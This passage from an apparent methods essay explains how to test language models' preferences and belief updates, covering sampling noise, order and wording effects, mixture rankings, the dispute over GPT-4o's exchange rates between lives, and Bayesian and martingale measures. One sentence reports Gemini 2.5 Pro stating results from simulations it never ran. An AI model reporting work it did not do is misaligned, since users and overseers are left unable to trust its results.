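Noise can also make orderly preferences look disorderly. Suppose a model chooses a small improvement over some alternative 70% of the time, and a larger improvement over the same alternative 75% of the time. With 20 answers to each question, as in the seven-step ladders that Ajayi and colleagues used, the expected counts are 14 and 15, but the difference between the observed counts has a standard deviation of 2.8. By the normal approximation, the larger improvement will get the lower count about 30% of the time, and the two will tie another 13% of the time. Reducing the risk of a false reversal to 5% would take about 400 answers to each question.

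Chance can also produce cycles. If the model picks A over B in 12 answers out of 20, B over C in 13 and C over A in 11, the majorities form a cycle, but a model that is indifferent among all three would often produce one too. Requiring at least 15 out of 20 in every link guards against this, because an indifferent model would reach 15 in a given link only 2% of the time. A cycle that isn't due to chance violates weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that a model that picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time also picks A over C at least half the time.

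A tester can judge a whole set of answers by simulating what noise alone would produce. Chawla and colleagues rank the items by their average share of wins, then fit a curve that links the gap between two items' averages to the chance that one beats the other, with the constraint that the curve never falls as the gap grows. They then use the curve to generate 1,000 artificial sets of answers with the same sample sizes as the real data, and check whether the real answers violate strong stochastic transitivity more than the artificial ones do.

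Within a single wording and order, the open model OLMo 3 7B's choice rates on the car dilemmas typically fell short of the condition by 9.2 percentage points more than noise would explain. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the excess was 0.02 points. Both excesses were statistically significant, but only the first would be large enough to matter to someone testing whether preferences are stable.

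### When choices and prices disagree

Loomes and Pogrebna show that noise around perfectly consistent preferences can produce more of one kind of conflict between choices and prices than the other. In the price experiment described earlier, one kind was about four times as common as the other, but that imbalance alone doesn't rule out noise as the cause.

In their example, 100 people value a safer and a riskier bet at the same sure sum on average, but their choices about the riskier bet vary more. The experimenter offers a slightly larger sure sum. Each person has a 0.27 probability of choosing the riskier bet over that sum, a 0.93 probability of choosing the sum over the safer bet, and an equal chance of choosing either bet over the other. The chance of making the first two choices and then completing the cycle by choosing the safer bet over the riskier one is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about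 13%, against under 3% for the opposite cycle. The experimenter might therefore see 12 cycles one way and 3 the other, a difference that would be statistically significant on a standard test.

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that if noise is equally likely to push an answer either way, a person with stable preferences who chooses the safer gamble more than half the time must also price it higher more than half the time. The two rates need not be equal. A model that chooses the safer gamble in 95% of answers and prices it higher in 60% could have one stable preference and noisier prices. Rates of 80% and 35% could not come from a stable preference, unless the second rate is below half only because of sampling error.

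By this standard, much of the evidence that people's preferences are inconsistent is weaker. O'Donoghue and colleagues examined 323 earlier experiments and, even under their strictest assumptions about noise, could rule out stable preferences in only 20%. But this test is weak because it uses only group totals. When they had choices and valuations from the same people, and assumed that noise and differences between people were normally distributed, they rejected stability in roughly 80% of 84 groups of data. The deviations had no consistent direction overall. They note that a rejection may mean only that the assumptions about noise were wrong.

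Loomes and Pogrebna's experiments suggest that noise explains some reversals but not the most striking ones. They asked 184 people to choose eight times between a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12. The same people also chose between each bet and various sure sums, four times for each sum. When Loomes and Pogrebna inferred the value of each bet from the choices involving sure sums, only 13 people's values contradicted their choices between the bets. When people stated the values directly, 118 people's values contradicted those choices. Of those 118, 85 valued the riskier bet at more than £12, the most that the safer bet could pay, and still chose the safer bet all eight times.

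Their way of inferring values suits models that switch back and forth between a bet and a sure sum as the sum rises, instead of switching at one clear point. In the first of their two experiments, people chose between each bet and nine sure sums from £4 to £12, and faced each choice four times. The estimated value of a bet starts at £3.50 and rises by 25p each time the person takes it, so someone who takes it in 16 of the 36 choices values it at £7.50. A tester can count a model's choices the same way before and after showing it the evidence, and can repeat each choice more often for a more precise estimate.

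### One noisy ranking or several

Some inconsistency in a model's choices may remain after a tester has allowed for noise. Chawla and colleagues attribute it to the model drawing on several rankings. The classic example is Condorcet's voting paradox. If a model follows A > B > C in a third of its answers, B > C > A in another third and C > A > B in the rest, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. These majority choices form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent.

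Other mixtures are impossible to detect from pairwise choices. Suppose a model follows A > B > C in 70% of answers and the reverse in 30%. It then chooses the earlier letter 70% of the time in every pair. A model that has only the first ranking but answers 60% of questions by coin toss would do the same, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7. Asking for a complete ranking in one answer might distinguish the two models, because the first should sometimes give the exact reverse order, but this changes the task and could change the preferences.

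Chawla and colleagues allow for coin tosses in their mixture model. The probability of picking i over j is

Σₖ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))],

where πₖ is how often the model uses ranking k, αₖ is how often it answers at random under that ranking, and θᵢₖ is the score of item i. On held-out pairs, the mixture's advantage over a single ranking was largest for the car dilemmas and atomic half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

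The fitted rankings are sometimes easy to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking of 50 cities by population placed Denver 41st, but two others, which together accounted for 41% of the model's answers, placed it third. This is a persistent confusion about one city, which more samples would not average out.

The number of rankings is less certain. The method allowed at most five, so the effective number of 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the car dilemmas is almost the maximum. On artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.86 on city populations, one of the tasks where the mixture improved predictions least. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like extra rankings.

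For a test with new evidence, it is useful to fit the "before" and "after" answers together in two ways, once with fixed rankings whose weights can change and once with rankings that can change too. If the first fit predicts held-out answers as well as the second, the tester has no reason to conclude that any ranking changed, even if many individual choices did.

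## Measuring the effects of wording, order and labels

A framing effect is a change in a model's answers caused by wording, option order or labels while the options stay the same. A single prompt can't show whether the model would have given the same preference if asked "Which would you choose?" instead of "Which do you prefer?", or whether it leans towards the first option on a list. A tester needs to measure these effects before introducing any evidence. If swapping two options moves a choice probability by 30 points, a move of 10 points after a news report could easily come from a small difference between the prompts used before and after the report.

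### Crossing wordings, orders and labels

The usual design crosses the factors, meaning it tests every combination of wording, order and labels. For example, four paraphrases, two option orders and two label sets (such as letters and digits) make 16 versions of one question. The tester asks each version many times and records whether the model picked a given outcome, regardless of its position or label. Putting each outcome in each position equally often is called counterbalancing.

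In this invented example, a model picks X with the following probabilities:

| Paraphrase | Letters, X first | Letters, X second | Digits, X first | Digits, X second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 61% | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 77% | 53% | 75% | 51% |
| 3 | 75% | 39% | 73% | 37% |
| 4 | 71% | 31% | 69% | 29% |

The overall average is p̄ = 60%. If each answer counts as 1 for X and 0 for the alternative, the variance of a single answer splits into parts:

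p̄(1 − p̄) = V(order) + V(wording) + V(labels) + V(interactions) + V(sampling).

The variance due to order is the average squared distance between the average for each order and the overall average. The model picks X 75% of the time when X comes first and 45% when it comes second. Both are 15 points from the overall average of 60%, so V(order) is 0.15², or 0.0225. The same calculation gives the parts for wording and labels. An interaction is the variance left over when the effect of one factor depends on another. The sampling part is the average of p(1 − p) over the 16 versions.

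| Source | Variance | Share of the variance between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 0.0225 | 75% |
| Wording | 0.0058 | 19% |
| Interaction of wording and order | 0.0017 | 6% |
| Labels | 0.0001 | Under 1% |
| Sampling | 0.2099 | Not applicable |
| Total | 0.2400 | |

Order matters even though sampling accounts for 87% of the variance of a single answer, because sampling error shrinks as the tester collects more answers and the 30-point order effect does not. The size of the order effect also depends on the wording. Swapping the options changes how often the model chooses X by 20 points under paraphrase 1 and by 40 under paraphrase 4. Under paraphrase 4, the model chooses X 70% of the time in one order and 30% in the other, although the average is 50%.

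A tester can only estimate these probabilities, and sampling noise inflates the figure in every row. With 100 answers to each version, the noise would add about 0.0001 to the figures for order and labels and about 0.0004 to those for wording and the interaction. The label effect in this example would therefore be too small to detect.

If the option labelled A always comes first, a model that favours the letter A gives the same answers as one that favours the first position. To tell these biases apart, the tester has to print the option labelled B first in half of the prompts.

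### A model that always picks the first option

Suppose a tester asks two models to choose between X and Y 50 times in each order. A model that always picks the first option picks X all 50 times when X comes first and never when Y does. A model that chooses at random picks X about 25 times in each order. Across both orders, each model picks X about half the time, so a random utility model fitted to the combined choices gives X and Y the same mean utility in both cases.

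Mazeika and colleagues think this is the right result because they interpret always answering "A" as indifference, which the format gives the model no other way to express. Their best example is GPT-4o's choice between a car and a sum of money. It took the car in both orders at $1,000 and the money in both orders at $10,000. At $3,000 it answered "A" in both orders. The lean towards "A" appeared only when the two options were about equally attractive. GPT-4o usually favoured "A" when it chose inconsistently between two outcomes, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually favoured "B".

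Some readers objected that a person who found such a question misguided would still pick something if forced to, and that the answer would be little evidence of what they would really do. The paper's lead author replied that indifferent people also have to pick something, and that a random utility model correctly records them as indifferent whether they always say "A" or alternate at random.

Mazeika and colleagues also report that, across many models, fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better when they average over both orders. This is weaker evidence of indifference than the car example, because a lean towards "A" unrelated to indifference would also worsen the fit, and averaging would also correct it.

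Alternatively, the model may have a preference that the lean hides. Suppose the two add in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), as they do in a logistic model. A preference for X worth 0.5 would make an unbiased model pick X 62% of the time. With an added lean of 5 towards the first option, the model picks X 99.6% of the time when X comes first and 1.1% when it comes second. The average is 50.3%, so the preference barely shows. If a text then removed only the lean, the average would rise to 62%, and the tester would report a preference that seemed to come from the evidence.

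Averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages avoids this problem. In this example, the log-odds are 5.5 and −4.5, which average to the true preference of 0.5. The method needs precise estimates of probabilities close to 0 and 1, so it works best when the tester can read the model's output probabilities.

The car example suggests testing the two readings by improving one option and checking whether the model then chooses it in both orders. An indifferent model should do so after a fairly small improvement, while a model with a strong lean may not do so even after a large one.

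Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, report a case that fits the second description. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, 960 investment questions that offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. Some questions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. The model picked the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time because its answers depended on the position of the options, though the near-even split looks like indifference or uncertainty. Raising the later payment from $100,000 to $500,000 made practically no difference, and neither did changing the label format. Indifference is a poor explanation because a model that understood the deadline would take the $20,000, and one that ignored it should respond to a fivefold increase in the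 later payment.

The same model's preference stayed stable when the options were swapped if the question set no deadline, so a tester who checked for order effects only on that easier question would have missed them. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also put the deadline questions to 29 other models. Only frontier models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family chose the option that met the deadline 95% to 100% of the time. Some smaller Claude models did so using a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

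Giving a model the option to say it is indifferent doesn't reliably show whether it has a preference, because models use such options inconsistently. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. The models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin, whereas people did so more often. But when Mahajan and colleagues had models compare abstract values, the models chose neutral answers at least 48% of the time. A model that never chooses the coin flip may have a preference, or it may have been trained to give a definite answer.

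### How far wording can change a choice

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) make the most dramatic claim about wording, that a minor change in a prompt's format can often reverse a model's choice. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and paraphrased each ten times to estimate how often a model endorsed a principle. They then measured how often it followed that principle in specific situations. The two rates differed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, the difference for GPT-4.1 was 1.00, a complete reversal.

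Many of the changes alter content as well as wording. In one situation, a self-driving car can swerve and hit one person instead of five. In a variant, swerving would hit two. A chooser may reasonably treat these differently because an extra person dies. One general question is whether people value looks over money in a partner, and in the matching situation the model plays Peter, who must choose between two women. Someone could believe that most people value looks and still play a Peter who doesn't. The paraphrases of the general questions come closer to pure rewording, but Gu and colleagues use them to estimate a single rate and compare it with the situations, so their figures mix framing effects with differences in content.

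A cleaner test appears in Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*. They started from the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and had a language model paraphrase it until they had 50 versions. They used each version to compare 200 pairs of first names in both orders, which makes 20,000 comparisons, and did the same for numbers and for the names of fictional cities. The table shows how often five models picked the option that came first:

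| Model | First names | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 51% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 57% | 57% |

Haiku's 82% means that swapping the order of two first names changed how often it chose a given name by 64 percentage points on average. A model's lean toward the first or second option also depends on the subject. GPT-5 Mini was nearly neutral on first names and numbers but picked the first of two cities only 39% of the time. A tester therefore can't measure a model's lean on one set of questions and subtract it from the results on another.

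Wording also affected preferences. Blumer and colleagues examined 21 distributions, each showing how the strength of one tendency, such as preferring larger numbers or names earlier in the alphabet, varied across the 50 prompts. All 21 were more spread out than sampling noise would explain, and for some tendencies, certain prompts produced the opposite preference. The effect of wording was generally largest for numbers. Prompts phrased as commands seemed to strengthen the lean towards the first option, but the researchers often found no obvious reason for a prompt's effect.

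One of the extreme results came from a prompt that asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which of two names it "would put first". The model overwhelmingly chose the name that comes first in the alphabet. It probably took the question to be about the order of a list, when the researchers meant to ask which name it ranked higher. An automatic paraphraser can introduce such ambiguities, so a tester should read every version before using it.

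Other studies found more stability. Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after translating the questions into six other languages, changing the capitalization, punctuation and spacing, adding typing errors, and rewording the question. They also replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as 1 and 2, Alpha and Beta, or Red and Blue. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

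This result is compatible with large framing effects on particular choices. A correlation over hundreds of outcomes depends mostly on large differences, such as the one between an asteroid strike and a free kayak, and few rewordings would change which of those a model prefers. First names don't differ this much, so wording can have more effect on the choice between them. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so if a rewording halved the gap between every pair of utilities, the correlation would still be 1 even though every preference had become weaker.

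The same caution applies to measured changes in preferences. For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues trained three open models on survey answers and varied the share from each of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. On questions covered by the training, the models sided with the larger group more often than its share of the answers. This exaggeration persisted when Liu and colleagues changed the prompts used to measure it, but smaller shifts may not.

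The order of the options alone could reverse the direction of a measured shift. Suppose a model picks X 60% of the time in both orders before it reads a text. Afterwards it picks X 80% of the time when X comes first and 30% when X comes second. A tester who always puts X first reports a rise of 20 points, and one who always puts X second reports a fall of 30. Averaging both orders gives a fall of 5 points, which hides the main effect, that the model now tends to pick whichever option comes first. The tester should therefore report the change for each order as well as the average.

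### The dispute over who would die

The sharpest disagreement about framing concerns the most widely quoted result in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They had asked the model to compare outcomes in which some number of people from each group are saved from terminal illness. They then fitted a curve to the utilities for each group,

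U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of people saved. If two groups have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is exp(gap in b / a). The exponential makes the rate very sensitive to small gaps. With a slope of 0.4, a gap of 0.73 gives an exchange rate of 6.2, and a gap of 0.21 gives 1.7.

A critic reran the experiment with the released code and changed the wording. The original question might offer a choice between saving 600 Christians and saving 500 Muslims. In the critic's version, the first option adds that the 500 Muslims die, and the other adds that the 600 Christians die. The critic argued that this only spells out what the original question must mean if the answers are to show how a model trades lives. GPT-4o's preferences became much weaker:

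| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original wording | Wording that states who dies |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but the differences between them shrank. The critic doubted that the remaining gap between Christians and atheists was distinguishable from zero, and concluded that the sizes of the fitted utilities are not stable across framings, even if some rankings are.

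The critic suspected that the models were treating the options as two pieces of news. In one order, GPT-4o mini had a 68% chance of preferring to receive $30 over a stranger being saved from terminal illness. When asked to explain this choice, it responded that the money would benefit it directly and that it had too little information about the effects of saving the person. The explanation did not suggest that taking the money would let the stranger die. When the prompt stated that the stranger would die, the model chose to save the life more than 99.9% of the time in both orders.

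The paper's lead author disputed this example because the model chose the life more than 95% of the time when he tried the same prompt. When the critic reran it, the model chose the money about 60% of the time in some tests and the life about 90% of the time in others. The example is therefore weak evidence of what GPT-4o mini prefers, but the exchange rates don't depend on it.

On the main point, the lead author replied that the team meant the options to be read as news. The model was supposed to compare the states of the world that each observation implied, relative to an assumed starting point, and the options were not meant to exclude each other. He said that an option stating that one group dies describes a different state of the world, so he would not expect the utilities to be the same. He added that the results had changed little when the team specified that the people "would otherwise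 die". He agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

The critic pointed out that if the options are news, as this defence claims, the utility of "an American is saved" includes everything the news implies about the world, and it no longer measures the value of an American life. In the critic's example, hearing that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is good news, because malaria is common there. Hearing the same about someone in the United States is more ambiguous, because it may mean that there is an outbreak. A person who values both lives equally could still prefer the Nigerian news. The lead author answered that the actual questions did not have this problem, because they were about terminal illness, which occurs everywhere.

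He also argued that the wording "who would otherwise die" made it fairly clear that only one group would be saved. The critic found this hard to reconcile with the earlier reply, and asked why stating it explicitly had made such a difference. The critic also noted that the published chart seemed to come from a version without that phrase. The discussion ended before either point was settled.

The critic has the stronger argument about what the exchange rates mean. If the two wordings describe the same choice, the rates depend heavily on framing. If they describe different choices, the original rates measure preferences about news and don't show that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person. But the lead author is right that a change in answers between the two wordings doesn't by itself show that a model is inconsistent, since a chooser with perfectly stable values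 could answer them differently.

### Drawing the line between framing and information

Tests of new evidence can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a tester records a baseline with the original wording, then shows the model a report about a hospital that can treat only one group of patients, and the model's preference between the groups becomes much weaker. The report may have changed how much the model values each group, or it may only have clarified that saving one group means letting the other die, which the baseline question left unclear.

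Two wordings differ only in framing if they give the same outcome in every state, with the same probabilities, and a reader could work this out from the words alone. "90% of patients survive" and "10% of patients die" meet this condition. "600 people are saved" and "600 people are saved and 500 others die" do not, unless the rest of the prompt makes clear that the 500 others die. The choice of labels can also break the condition. Red and Blue are neutral names for a kayak and a horse, but they may suggest political parties when the options are American policies.

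Before seeing any answers, the tester has to decide which wordings add information and which only change the framing. Otherwise, people can attribute a changed answer to new information or to framing depending on whether they want to defend or criticize the model. Personas and long conversations raise a similar problem, since they can change answers without rewording the question.

Asking the model how it understood each wording makes the sorting less subjective. The tester can present each wording in separate conversations and ask, "If option A happens, what happens to the people in option B?" If the model answers that they die in 95% of conversations with one wording and 40% with the other, the wordings carry different information for that model, even if the tester meant them to be equivalent. The tester can then add the missing fact to every prompt, both before and after the evidence is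 introduced, or drop the unclear wording from the set of paraphrases.

The treatment example needs this check too. "Option R pays 100 if the treatment works" leaves open what happens if the treatment fails, and a model might assume a partial refund. Every version should therefore state that R pays nothing if the treatment fails and that the model can take only one of the two options. The tester can then vary the verb, the order and the labels, and treat any difference in the answers as a framing effect.

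## Measuring how far beliefs move

Choices alone cannot show how far a report has moved a model's beliefs. A model that still picks the sure 50 after the favourable trial report may have learned nothing from it, or may have distrusted it and changed its beliefs by the right amount for a doubtful report. A tester therefore needs to measure separately what the model believes before and after the report, and how informative the model considers the report to be.

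### The expected move and the observed move

The tester first asks the model how likely the treatment is to work, which gives the prior. They then ask how likely the model would be to see such a report if the treatment works, and how likely if it doesn't. These two answers give the likelihoods. After showing the report, the tester repeats the first question to get the posterior. The tester asks each question in its own conversation and samples many answers, because stated probabilities vary between samples, as choices do.

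The easiest way to compare the answers is in odds. The odds of a claim with probability p are p / (1 − p), and Bayes' theorem says that evidence multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after − log-odds before = ln(P(E | H) / P(E | not H)).

In the treatment example, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the log-odds should rise by ln 3, or 1.10. That takes the belief from 0.40 to 0.667. If the model's answer is 0.55 instead, its log-odds have risen by only 0.61, which is 55% of the expected increase.

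Log-odds are a better unit than percentage points because the size of a correct move in percentage points depends on where the belief starts. The same report should raise a belief of 0.40 by 27 points but a belief of 0.90 by only 6. In log-odds both moves are 1.10, so a tester can pool questions with different priors. However, a stated probability of 1 has infinite log-odds, so the tester has to replace it with a slightly lower value. The choice of value can greatly change the result. From a prior of 0.50, a move to 0.99 counts as 4.6 and a move to 0.999999 counts as 13.8, so it is best to fix the replacement value before seeing the data.

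Testers should take the likelihoods from the model, because it may treat the report as weak evidence. If it assigns such a report a probability of 0.6 if the treatment works and 0.5 if it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and its belief should rise only from 0.40 to 0.44. A tester who assumed a ratio of 3 would conclude that the model had updated too little when it had updated correctly. A model can also update consistently from absurd likelihoods, so testing whether it gives reports too little weight requires separate evidence about how reliable such reports are.

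### One conversation or several

If all four questions appear in one conversation, the model can calculate the last answer from its earlier numbers. Asking each question in a separate conversation prevents this, but the answers may then be inconsistent for reasons unrelated to the report.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models about related future events, such as whether a film would get a review score of 95% or higher. They measured how often the models made three errors: giving two descriptions of the same event different probabilities, giving an event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it, and giving a complete set of alternatives probabilities that don't add up to 1. Each error exposes the model to a Dutch book, a set of bets that look fair by its own probabilities but lose money whatever happens. For example, if a model gives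 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, it should be willing to pay $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if the first occurs and $0.50 for a bet that returns $1 if the second occurs. It would then pay $1.10 in total and get back $1.

When the questions were in separate conversations, models made these errors in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and error. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but don't keep one set of beliefs across conversations. Sampling noise may explain part of the difference, since two independent answers about complementary events seldom add up to exactly 1.

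For a preference test, separate conversations are still the better main measure, because the model also chooses between R and S in a fresh conversation, where it can't see the probabilities it gave earlier. Averaging many answers reduces the noise. Asking everything again in one conversation is a useful second check, because a model that passes it but fails across conversations can apply the rule but isn't applying it to a stable set of beliefs.

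### When every update is too small

With an open-weight model, a tester can read beliefs from token probabilities instead of asking the model for numbers. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, using models from five families that had not been trained as assistants. In one item, the prompt ended with "My favourite author is", and they computed the probability of each of several names coming next. They then inserted a sentence such as "I prefer reading social observers" and computed the probabilities again. To get the likelihoods for Bayes' theorem, they put the name first and computed the probability of the sentence about reading.

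For two candidate answers c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, the two moves are

expected = ln(P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)),

observed = ln(P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)) − ln(P(c₁) / P(c₂)).

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed moves over the whole dataset, here 6,460 comparisons in ten categories. Imran and colleagues also report the slope of the observed moves against the expected ones, which would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian, and how often the two moves had the same direction:

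| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models had higher coefficients, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size. But the coefficient is itself a correlation, so it doesn't measure whether updates are the right size. A model would have a coefficient of 1 even if every update were exactly half as large as it should be, or if it added the same error to every update. In the table, the larger GPT-2 model has the higher coefficient but the lower slope, and even the best model there moved only about half as far as its own likelihoods implied.

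A tester should report the correlation and the slope together, along with the fitted line's intercept, which would reveal a constant error. Imran and colleagues tried using the average squared difference between expected and observed moves instead. They found that a model that gives every word the same probability gets a perfect score, even though its predictions carry no information, because its expected and observed moves are both zero.

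The low slopes don't prove that the models underweight evidence. If token probabilities are only a rough proxy for what a model believes, errors in the expected moves will lower the fitted slope. Imran and colleagues found that the slope was lower for less probable pieces of evidence, and a long sentence has a low probability whatever it says, so the proxy could explain some of the shortfall. They also say it is unclear whether these probabilities match the beliefs a model would act on. Predicting which name a stranger will write after "My favourite author is" differs from holding a belief about whether a treatment works.

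### Models that work out the answer

For models that can reason before answering, Filbry and colleagues compared stated posteriors with correct ones in two settings. In ProteinWorld, which they built, the model runs experiments to identify which of eight invented types an invented protein belongs to. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and the full statistical rules linking types to results, so there is a single correct posterior. The second setting is Twenty Questions with animals. Nobody can write down the correct likelihoods for this game, so the reference posterior uses the model's own judgement of how probable each answer is for each animal.

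They scored the gap between the correct distribution p and the model's distribution q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q),

which is zero only when the two match. This measure doesn't show which way the model erred. If the correct belief is 0.667, stated beliefs of 0.55 and 0.77 both score about 0.028, although the first moved too little and the second too far.

None of the five models updated accurately without reasoning. On ProteinWorld, the newer ones often identified the most likely type but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the correct answer on the simple version of ProteinWorld, however many experiments they were shown. Gemma 4 31B, also with reasoning, stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods through ten rounds of Twenty Questions. On a harder version of ProteinWorld, where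 the posterior has no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but then reported results from simulations it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and its error fell nearly to zero.

ProteinWorld mostly tests calculation, since the prompt includes every number that Bayes' theorem needs. A news report about a treatment includes none of them, so Twenty Questions is a closer comparison. Reasoning also improved performance there, but less completely.

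### Predicting the change from the starting belief

The next measure needs no likelihoods. If beliefs have the martingale property, a model's starting belief shouldn't predict which way the belief will move. He and colleagues turned this into a regression over many questions:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error.

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. With a score of 0.10, the average change in a belief that starts at 0.8 is 0.06 higher than in one that starts at 0.2. A negative score means beliefs move back towards the middle.

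The researchers calculated the score for six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, as they reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a paper. They tested each model on each task under three system prompts, and the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for opinions. On forecasts, combinations with scores further from zero made less accurate predictions. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

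The three exceptions are odd because they all came from paper reviews under a prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing view, which should have produced the most entrenchment. The way He and colleagues measured belief may partly explain them. After each step, a second model read the reasoning and gave its own probability for the claim. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people, but they measure how far the reasoning would persuade a reader, which may differ from what the first model would say if asked.

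The score cannot detect a model that ignores all evidence, and neither can the averaging condition it is based on. A model whose beliefs all rise by 10 points regardless of what it reads also gets a perfect score of zero, because the rise changes β₀ but not the slope. Showing the model only favourable reports also distorts the score. With a likelihood ratio of 3, a perfect Bayesian's belief of 0.40 rises by 27 points and a belief of 0.80 rises by 12, which gives a slope of −0.36.

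Measurement noise causes a less obvious problem, which Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, point out. If the measured starting belief happens to be too high, the measured change will be too low by the same amount, so noise alone creates a negative slope. For an agent whose beliefs have the martingale property, and with independent errors in each measurement, the expected score is

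−(variance of the noise) / (variance of true beliefs + variance of the noise).

If true starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.20 across questions and each measurement has an error of 0.10, the score is −0.01 / 0.05 = −0.20. This is twice the size of the largest average He and colleagues found and has the opposite sign, so noise of this kind would have hidden entrenchment in their data rather than created it.

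A tester can avoid the bias by measuring each starting belief twice, in separate conversations, then using the first measurement to calculate the change and the second as the predictor in the regression. The errors in the two measurements are independent, so noise no longer pushes the slope below zero.

### Letting the model continue by itself

Sequence tests check the martingale property directly in text that the model generates. The model produces a series of observations or answers, each of which it can see when producing the next. Since it is only reading its own output, it learns nothing about the world, and its average prediction should stay where it was:

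average of P(answer a, k steps from now) = P(answer a, next).

The average is over everything the model might write in between.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used this idea on models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. In one experiment, models saw 50 coin flips and then generated more. When they generated 25 new flips, most models stayed within the range that a Bayesian reference would produce, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, more models fell outside that range. Most also failed when the data were numbers from a bell curve. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian.

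They acknowledge that longer sequences make the test harder to pass. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step will make at least one in 22% of sequences of 25 flips and in 63% of sequences of 100. A failure on long sequences could therefore reflect occasional errors more than a steady drift in belief.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved the test from coin flips to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told a model to answer the same question repeatedly, one letter per line, and recorded the probability of every option at each step. They measured drift as the average distance between the model's predictions for its next answer and for an answer several steps later. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. Starting the list with five answers the model had given in separate conversations removed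 much of the drift.

Kim and colleagues liken the early answers to a warm-up period and suggest that the settled probabilities show what the model really believes, but their accuracy figures make that doubtful. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly but only 50% of the time when its answer came from the unseeded list, so the list often settled on worse answers. With five seed answers, accuracy returned to 78%, but the calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, rose from 0.127 to 0.197. Kim and colleagues themselves say that a stable sequence of beliefs can be poorly calibrated.

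These tests also give the model no new information from outside, which is what a preference test depends on. A model that passes may still ignore a medical report or accept it uncritically. The practical lesson for testers is to avoid asking for the same probability several times in one conversation, because the first few answers may shift without any evidence.

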